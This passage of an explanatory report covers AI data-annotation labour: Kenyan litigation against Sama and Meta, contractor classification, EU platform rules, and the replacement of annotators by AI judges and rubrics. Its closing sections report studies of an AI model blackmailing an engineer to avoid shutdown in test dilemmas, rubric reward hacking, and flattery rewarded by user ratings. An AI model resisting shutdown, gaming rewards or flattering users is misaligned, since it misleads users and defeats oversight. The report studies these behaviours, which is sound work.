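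Most people would think it unfair for a driver to charge a stranded man $5,000 for a lift out of the desert, even though the lift leaves him better off. Low-paid annotation could be unfair in the same way. Its defenders can answer that a developer that hires nobody in Nairobi does even less for people there, yet nobody accuses it of exploiting them. It seems odd that a company could escape blame by offering no jobs. Critics reply that the job should be compared with the same job at higher pay, which the developer could provide.

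The income evidence is therefore a good argument against abolishing these jobs, but a weak one against improving them unless buyers would respond by leaving.

### Sama after 2023

Sama is the best-known test of whether customers leave a vendor. Most of its legal trouble came from content moderation, not chatbot annotation. Content moderators review posts that may break a social network's rules. But both kinds of work raise the question of whether customers are responsible for a vendor's workers.

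Daniel Motaung, who led an attempt to unionise Sama's Facebook moderators in 2019, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union-busting. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. In January 2023 Sama stopped doing content moderation and cut about 200 jobs. More than 180 moderators then sued over their dismissal and alleged that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Sama said it had followed Kenyan law throughout the redundancies.

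Meta argued that Kenyan courts couldn't hear the cases because it had no base in Kenya and didn't employ the moderators. Judges repeatedly disagreed, as Nothias recounts in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. One judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts in Facebook's software. That reasoning could matter to annotators who work in a developer's software and follow its guidelines.

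In June 2023 the labour court ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and Meta to provide psychiatric care. Mediation failed later that year, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of buying time. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases proceed. The labour court later refused to pause the moderators' case while Meta and Sama petitioned the Supreme Court, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Court allows Facebook moderators’ case against Meta to proceed*. In April 2026, nearly four years after Motaung sued, the court was still summoning witnesses from both companies for cross-examination, according to Capital Business's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026).

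Sama had meanwhile continued to annotate data for Meta. In February 2026, some of its workers told two Swedish newspapers that they had labelled intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses, including footage of people undressing and having sex. Less than two months later, Meta ended the contract. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that most of the employees being laid off worked on that programme. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see* reports that the laid-off employees got six days' notice.

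Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards, but wouldn't specify which ones. Sama said nobody had told it of any failure. Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* quotes the company's claim that staff received "living wages and full benefits" and on-site counselling. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement alleged that Meta was retaliating against workers who had spoken out. In November 2026, Perrigo reported that Sama, citing the lawsuits, was winding down and liquidating its assets.

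### Two readings of Sama's collapse

On one reading, Sama's case shows that enforcing standards destroys jobs. Workers sued, Sama became an expensive and embarrassing partner, and customers moved their work elsewhere. SOMO's *Kenya* cites a media investigation that found Meta's moderation work had moved to Ghana. Kenya's president, William Ruto, said that Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda because of its trouble in Kenya.

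Labour organisations see the same events as a failure to hold the customer responsible. Equidem argues in *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* that Meta cut its ties to evade accountability instead of correcting the harm. On this view, customers can leave with few consequences because the law holds the vendor responsible first, and a rule that applied to customers wherever they moved the work would remove much of the reason to move.

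The timing makes the first reading doubtful. Sama survived almost four years of litigation before Meta left, and went into liquidation about seven months after losing a major contract. The immediate trigger for the layoffs seems to have been either the reports about the glasses or the unspecified failings that Meta alleged. Sama also has a reason to blame the lawsuits, since having depended too heavily on one customer would look worse. But legal costs and bad publicity could have stopped Sama from replacing Meta, so the lawsuits may well have contributed. Its accounts would show how legal costs compared with lost revenue.

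By April 2026, no court had decided whether the companies in the Sama case broke the law, so it is also an odd example of enforced standards. The case is better evidence about the cost of long, uncertain litigation than about the cost of higher pay.

Customers can also end contracts with vendors in countries with stronger labour protections. Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 when its moderation contract with Meta ended. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a small union is suing both companies for alleged retaliation, since more than half of those workers had begun legal action over pay discrimination. But the end of a contract doesn't prove retaliation, and the main unions had agreed to the redundancy package.

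### Kenya's bill on outsourcing

Kenya's government responded to the Sama litigation with a bill that would make it harder to sue an outsourcing company's customer. The petitioners quoted in Radio Generation's *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms' immunity law* say Clause 10 of the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill would make only the outsourcing company liable, even when the customer provides the tools and manages the work.

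Sama's link to the bill is unusually explicit. Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech*, write that the company took its problem to President Ruto. In December 2024, he told a public meeting attended by Sama that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". Mutemi calls this "legislative capture". Meta has denied lobbying for the bill.

The Senate passed the bill in August 2025. Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* (2025) gives the main argument for the bill, that making customers liable would drive away foreign companies and the jobs they bring. Thirty-six digital workers, labour advocates and civil society organisations asked the High Court to stop the bill, but a judge dismissed the case as premature (Lawi, 2026, *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill*). In July 2026 the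 bill was before the National Assembly (Kipruto, 2026, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*).

Sama has gone into liquidation. If only the vendor is liable and it has no money left, workers who win in court may collect very little.

### Employee or contractor?

In the United States, the main dispute is whether annotators are legally the vendors' employees. Two former workers sued Scale AI in San Francisco in December 2024 and January 2025, and another sued Surge AI in May 2025. They alleged that the vendors had wrongly classified annotators as independent contractors and underpaid them. If courts agreed, vendors could owe annotators minimum wages, overtime and pay for some of the time they spend on training and tests.

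California's usual test is strict. It treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves all three of these things:

- The worker is free from the company's control and direction.
- The work is outside the company's usual business.
- The worker has an established, independent business or trade of the same kind.

Vendors set the rates, impose target times and suspend accounts, which looks a lot like control, though they can argue that annotators choose their hours, turn down projects and work for competitors. The second condition is probably the hardest for vendors to meet, because a company that sells annotation can't easily say that annotation is outside its usual business. It would have to present itself as a marketplace that only introduces annotators to customers, which is hard to reconcile with training the annotators and grading their work.

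Employee status could make annotation jobs scarcer and less flexible. A vendor that must pay for waiting time has a reason to hire fewer people, schedule their shifts and refuse those who can work only a few irregular hours. Many annotators value that flexibility, although the law doesn't require employers to take it away.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

EU member states had to put the Platform Work Directive into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive covers work done entirely online, although it is best known for its effect on delivery riders and drivers. It applies to companies that provide a service at a customer's request, at least partly through a website or app. Organising people's paid work must be an essential part of that service, and the company must use automated systems to monitor those people or make decisions about them. Annotation platforms that automatically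 allocate tasks or track activity appear to fit this definition.

If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the platform employs them, and the platform has to prove otherwise. National law and practice, read in light of the EU court's rulings, determine what counts as control. An annotator with fixed rates and timed tasks has a reasonable case for being an employee, and a stronger one than a lawyer who negotiates a fee and works unsupervised.

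Some protections apply even to people who really are self-employed. Only a human can decide to suspend or close an account, and the platform must explain the decision in writing and review it on request. This would help annotators whose accounts are now suspended without explanation, but a platform could still keep an account open without offering the annotator any tasks.

The directive covers work done in the EU, wherever the vendor is based. It protects an annotator in Berlin who works for a Californian platform, but not one in Nairobi, even if the finished chatbot is sold in Berlin. Vendors could therefore send more work outside the EU, except where they need European languages or qualifications.

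### What annotators have organised

In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who worked on content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union in Kenya with support from the country's communications workers' union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Kenya's Data Labelers Association represents a wider range of data workers. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to annotate pornography for eight hours a day and then work a second job sending sexual messages while posing as a chatbot. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) reports that the association wants better pay, mental health services and benefits, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. It also has a code of conduct, which binds a company only if the company agrees to it or a customer writes it into a contract.

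These groups have won publicity and access to the courts, but few clear concessions from companies. Meta entered mediation with the moderators but didn't settle. Sama stopped doing content moderation, which ended both the harmful work and the jobs, and later said it regretted taking the work on. Organising is difficult when annotators work alone at home, can't name their customer and may lose access to tasks at any time. A strike is also less effective if the vendor can quickly give the same tasks to people in another country.

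### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would change | How annotators could lose work |
|---|---|---|
| Wage floor | Sets a minimum rate, ideally including unpaid time | Buyers order less or move to a country without the floor |
| Buyer liability | Lets annotators sue the developer as well as the vendor | Developers avoid countries or vendors that seem legally risky |
| Disclosure of suppliers | Shows annotators and the public who buys the work | Little direct risk, though bad publicity may end a contract |
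| Independent ratings | Lets buyers and annotators compare vendors | Buyers drop a low-scoring vendor instead of helping it improve |

If annotators' pay makes up 65% of a developer's bill, a wage floor that raises pay by 50% increases the bill by about a third, provided the vendor's own share stays the same in dollars. Annotators as a group still earn more unless the developer cuts the hours it buys by more than a third. But those who lose their jobs bear the whole loss, and a country with a national floor could lose nearly all of its work if a neighbour offers the old price. A developer could avoid this by writing the same minimum into all its contracts, adjusted for local living costs.

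Buyer liability addresses the imbalance in the Sama case most directly, because a developer can't escape an existing claim by letting its vendor fail. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Mutemi's organisation, The Oversight Lab, called for compensation for affected workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. If Kenya alone imposed liability, though, developers could choose another country for their next contract. Liability in the developer's home country would be harder to avoid.

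Disclosure costs far less. Many clothing brands already publish lists of the factories they use, and developers could likewise name their data vendors without revealing what each project is for. This wouldn't raise pay by itself, but it would make the other remedies easier to use, since annotators can't sue or bargain with a company they can't identify.

Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, already rates platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. These ratings work only if buyers care about them, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Buyers told researchers from the consultancy Banyan Global that a vendor's social impact was "the cherry on top". Ratings can also leave out the biggest risk, which is that one large customer will leave. Vota argues that the development organisations which backed the idea of hiring poor young people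 for digital work never accounted for this risk.

Developers could reduce that danger by agreeing to pay for a notice period when they end a contract. Three months' pay for Sama's 1,108 workers, at the trial's figure of $301 a month, would have cost about $1 million. This would have given the workers time to look for other jobs without raising the cost of their labour during the contract. Such a clause might make a developer slightly more reluctant to sign, but a developer that would refuse over that sum was probably not offering secure jobs.

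## Replacing hired annotators with AI judges, rubrics and user ratings

A developer that doesn't want to pay annotators, or be responsible for their working conditions, can replace much of their work with three methods, though each still needs some human work. With AI feedback, a language model compares or grades the chatbot's answers. With rubric grading, experts write criteria for each prompt and a language model checks answers against them. With user feedback, the developer trains on how customers rate the chatbot or behave after reading a reply.

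| Substitute | Human work it removes | Human work it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | Reading and comparing answers | Writing the judge's instructions, and often labelling some examples |
| Rubric grading | Grading each answer | Writing the criteria, or model answers from which an AI can derive them |
| User feedback | Hiring people to judge | Choosing and filtering the signals, while users do the judging for free |

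*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes giving AI judges nearly the same guidelines as the project's human annotators, along with up to eight labelled comparisons as examples.

### From written principles to a reward model

Anthropic pioneered AI feedback in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles. Its reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI comparisons. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, then tested a version at Google that used AI comparisons alone:

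1. The researchers write instructions for the judge. These can be a single sentence asking which answer is better, or detailed criteria like those that human annotators receive.
2. The judge, a language model, reads the instructions, a prompt and two answers, and explains which answer is better.
3. A program adds this explanation to the text and asks for a verdict. It records the probabilities that the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next token.
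4. The program repeats this with the answers in the opposite order and averages the results.
5. A reward model learns to predict the averaged probabilities, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The label is then 0.6. If $z$ is the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B, the loss is

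$$-0.6 \log \sigma(z) - 0.4 \log\big(1-\sigma(z)\big),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(z) = 0.6$, or a gap of about 0.4. A person's click would have recorded only that A won. The AI label also shows that the choice was close, although 0.6 is the judge's confidence and not the share of people who would prefer A.

Averaging over both answer orders matters most for weak judges. When Lee and colleagues swapped the answers, their smallest judge picked the same position 56% of the time, compared with 18% for their largest.

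Written principles can override much of an AI judge's default preferences. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a model propose principles that would explain a set of human choices, such as selecting the more polite answer, and kept the ones that best predicted those choices. They also repeated the process with every human choice reversed. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time by default and 66% of the time when given the recovered principles. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so a developer can't assume that a cheap judge will follow its instructions.

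### Cost and quality

Lee and colleagues trained one set of chatbots on human comparisons and another on AI comparisons, then had people judge the results. Their study is now mainly of historical interest, but few others have compared human and AI feedback so directly.

| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
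| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human choices, summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human choices, helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Estimated cost per comparison | $0.67 | $0.06 |

People liked chatbots trained with AI labels about as much as those trained with human labels, even though the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. Training also made summaries longer with either kind of label, from an average of 132 characters to 161 with human labels and 164 with AI labels. After an adjustment for length, the win rates for summaries fell to 61% with human labels and 59% with AI labels.

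Both costs are estimates from price lists. The AI figure uses GPT-4's prices, although Google's PaLM 2 did the labelling, and the human figure of 67 cents uses the rate for a simple classification service. A careful ten-minute comparison by a person would cost far more, but the person could check an answer's references, which an AI judge can't do if it can't open them.

More recent figures suggest a larger saving. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a human label cost 8.3 cents and a label from GPT-5.2 about 0.1 cents. But those labels only marked TikTok comments as hateful or not, and the study's hourly rate of £9 implies that people spent about 25 seconds on each one. Comparing chatbot answers can take much longer. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds for an ordinary comparison, and the AI calls cost a negligible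 amount compared with the annotators' work.

That project also tried dividing the work between people and a model. Annotators compared two answers and marked the passages they liked or disliked, and a model rewrote each disliked passage. Every rewrite produced a new pair, the answer before and after the change. This took 455 seconds and gave an average of 10.4 pairs, or about 44 seconds of human time per pair. The pairs overlap heavily, so they contain less information than ten separate comparisons, but they show the chatbot which passage was at fault.

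### Where AI judges and people differ

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of AI and human preferences. It compares three models' choices with people's on 27,734 pairs of answers from LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment. It excludes questions with an objectively correct answer.

| Judge | Agrees with people | Agrees with the other judges | Picks the second answer |
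|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 81.8% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5% | 82.6% | 52.1% |

AI judges that agree with people 70% of the time come close to the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators. But the judges agree with each other much more than with people. This could mean that individual people's votes are noisier than the judges'. It could also mean that the judges share biases, which adding more judges wouldn't cancel out.

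Wedgwood and colleagues looked for shared biases using the method that Movva and colleagues had applied to human votes. GPT-5.1 and Claude penalised answers that fulfilled a harmful request about six percentage points more than people did. Many of the human votes came from LMArena, whose visitors often favoured unsafe answers, so a developer may well prefer the judges' scoring here. Claude was also the only judge to mark answers down for expressing a personal stance without a disclaimer about being an AI.

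The judges' preferences also differed from people's on ordinary advice. All three favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the latter. Both groups preferred advice framed in terms of emotions and empathy to advice about growth and resilience, but the judges' preference was stronger by at least seven points. A chatbot trained on these judgments could therefore become more orderly and more consoling than people want.

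GPT-5.1 also chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where it chose the OpenAI answer and people didn't, the two answers differed in whether they fulfilled a harmful request. A preference for familiar prose could explain many of the others. If so, a developer that uses another company's model as a judge may end up with some of that company's style in its own model.

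The evidence on length is more mixed. On Reddit threads about academic life, GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal comments than Reddit's users did, but it agreed with the users on only about 30% of pairs, less than the 50% expected by chance. The model's preferences may be consistently opposite to the users', but swapping the preferred and rejected comments by mistake would also turn the usual 70% agreement into 30%, so the result needs checking. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found that AI judges sometimes responded differently from people to length, depending on the dataset.

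The best recent test of formatting preferences, in *Judging the Judges* (2026), is small. Two people chose between versions with and without Markdown in 30 pairs, and picked the Markdown version 57% of the time. Four of five AI judges picked it between 17 and 40 percentage points more often. The margin of error on the human figure is about 13 points, which is enough to cast doubt on the smallest of these gaps but not the largest. In an earlier test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 also strongly preferred bold text and lists.

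Telling an AI judge what a particular user likes helps only partly. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges and reward models on artificial pairs of answers that differed in style and in the values they expressed. With no information about the user, the models tended to choose wordy, confident answers. Given a full profile of the user, the best model chose the right answer about 75% of the time, compared with over 99% when a strong model saw only the relevant preferences. When a user's style preferences conflicted with their values, the models tended to choose the answer that matched the style preferences.

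### Ratings and behaviour from users

Users' reactions are numerous and come from the people the chatbot is supposed to serve. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used heart emojis as its training signal because they were plentiful, clearly positive and correlated with long-term satisfaction. But one sign of satisfaction was whether users came back, and a flattering reply can both earn a heart and bring the user back. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, which used thumbs-up ratings, is a warning about the risk of rewarding flattery.

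Meta gives an unusually detailed account of such signals. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tested five signals:

- whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes
- a heart
- a thumbs-up
- a thumbs-down
- written feedback

It ended up using only the first and the thumbs-up, and only to help select training examples. Trained annotators' comparisons remained the main source of reward because users' signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. One plausible reason is that a user may continue a conversation either because the reply was delightful or because it failed to answer the question.

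Meta's project aimed to increase engagement, but it also changed the chatbot's style. The share of replies with a positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and emoji use surged in versions 11 and 12. Version 12 won 70.7% of its comparisons under a reward model trained on user traffic, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta blamed over-optimization, changed its annotation guidelines and data, and brought emoji use back down.

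Emojis alone can't explain the failure, because version 11 also had a surge in emojis and raised the same measure by 18.2%. Nie and colleagues also don't show whether the emojis came from users' reactions or from annotators' choices. Their account is better evidence that a developer with millions of users to learn from may still want hired annotators.

### Why developers buy rubrics and checkable tasks

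The market's shift towards expert tasks, evaluations and practice environments is reasonable. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) favour rubrics over comparisons because reward models trained on comparisons tend to pick up surface traits such as length, and need a great many comparisons. A rubric can also be used to grade any new answer to the same prompt, whereas a comparison covers only two particular answers, which become less relevant as the chatbot changes.

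Tasks with checkable results go further in replacing annotators, because a program can grade millions of attempts at almost no cost and without favouring any style of prose. But somebody has to supply the tasks. willdepue argues that developers are running out of hard tasks on the internet and already get a large fraction of them from human experts. He also expects each new dataset to become more valuable as models improve, since fixing the last few failures may enable a model to do a whole job.

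Rubrics extend this kind of training to questions whose answers no program can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites research in which training on a mixture of checkable problems and rubric-graded questions worked better than training on either alone.

Gunjal and colleagues score an answer by adding the weights of the criteria it meets and dividing by the total weight:

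$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the AI grader marks the answer $y$ as meeting the criterion and 0 if not. A mathematics problem with a known solution is a special case with one criterion, that the answer is correct.

### Grading a retirement speech

Suppose a user wants a two-minute speech for their colleague Maureen, who is retiring after 31 years in a hospital kitchen. She hates fuss, and the user mentions the day she served lunch during a flood. The rubric below is invented, but it uses the weights from Gunjal and colleagues: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

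| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions her 31 years in the kitchen | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Has no more than 300 words | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the story of the flood | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Is warm without gushing | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Ends with a toast | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids inventing facts about her | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 4.6 | 4.3 / 4.6 = 0.93 | 3.9 / 4.6 = 0.85 |

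Draft A is dry and affectionate, while Draft B calls Maureen "a beacon of light in all our lives". A correctly scores higher on the rubric, but only because the grader decided that B gushes. A grader who tolerated more sentiment would pass B on that criterion, raising its score to 1.00 and putting it ahead. The choice between the drafts therefore depends on the same kind of judgement as an ordinary comparison.

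A rubric also affects style through what it leaves out. This rubric doesn't penalise clichés, so a speech full of them can get a perfect score. The developer could add a criterion for clichés, but would then need others for forced jokes, stiff phrasing and all the other ways a speech can be bad.

Training a model against a rubric can improve its score on the rubric while making its answers worse overall. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, while 8.6% went to checking for errors or unwanted content. They trained a small model on medical questions with an accurate grader, then had three leading models judge its answers against those it gave before training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the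 rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not.

The reason seems to be that the trained model wrote down everything that might earn a point. On seven-point scales, the judges' ratings rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells expert data, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the flaws of rubrics. But the judges were all language models, and the researchers didn't test their explanation by retraining the model with more negative criteria.

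*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result in medical consultations. After training, one answer to the message "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long and still failed both criteria that physicians had set for it. A short list of danger signs would probably have helped a worried parent more.

But rubrics don't always make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on expert-written criteria for following instructions cut the average answer from 1,097 tokens to 733. The effect on length seems to depend on what the criteria ask for.

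The AI judging in that experiment cost about $12 for the whole training run, roughly the price of one careful WebGPT comparison at the rates assumed earlier. That figure excludes the cost of writing about 3,000 criteria for 402 prompts, which would be about $10,000 if an expert paid $50 an hour spent half an hour on each prompt.

AI models can also write some of the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained models with different kinds of feedback and scored them on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Training with human-written rubrics gave a score of 34.8%. Rubrics that an AI wrote with the help of reference answers did about as well, at 35.9%, but without reference answers the score was 32.0%. Expert knowledge still mattered, but experts could supply it by writing reference answers instead of rubrics.

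### Training on a description of good character

A developer can also train its chatbot on a written description of how it should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and states that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several training methods by putting models in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 initially misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the transcripts also showed good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of transcripts.

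A very different dataset, in which *users* face the dilemmas and ask for advice, did just as well with about 1/28 as much text. Claude drafted and revised each user's request, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Without that final rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

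This is good evidence that explaining the reasons for good behaviour can work better than only demonstrating it. But the tests measured misconduct, so they don't show whether the same training would make a chatbot less wordy or less flattering. Kutasov and colleagues also stress that this training doesn't replace well-designed reinforcement learning.

Two Anthropic employees, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, led the writing of the constitution. The credits also list three other people by name, "several Claude models" and many unnamed contributors. The company's staff may be Claude's main instructors on values, but the evidence here is not enough to establish that.

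Anthropic's staff, not annotators, decide which values the document contains. Developers' staff already had much of this power, because they wrote the annotators' guidelines and sometimes the demonstrations. But a model now applies the text where annotators used to, and earlier training on human feedback partly shaped how that model judges answers. When Claude rewrites an answer to make it more thoughtful, its idea of thoughtful prose may come partly from annotators who chose between answers years ago. The staff are therefore probably the main source of Claude's values, but the source of its tone is much less clear.

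### Is human annotation ending?

The rapid growth in data vendors' revenue suggests that developers still need human work. willdepue bets that they will keep buying it until AI can do nearly everything else in the economy. But most of the vendors' revenue probably comes from work other than comparing chatbot answers.

Open recipes such as Rufus-Air need no new human comparisons, and an AI judge is so much cheaper that a developer needs a specific reason to pay a person. Yet Meta kept annotators' choices as the main reward signal in training its AI characters, and OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors in 2026 to rate ChatGPT's replies. Human comparisons are probably becoming a smaller share of the training data without disappearing.

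Developers seem most likely to keep using hired annotators to judge tone. No program can check whether a reply to a grieving user is appropriately warm, and a rubric that includes warmth still leaves the grader to decide what counts. AI judges can decide cheaply, but they favour emotional and empathetic framing more than people do, and a developer would need to compare their choices with people's to discover that.
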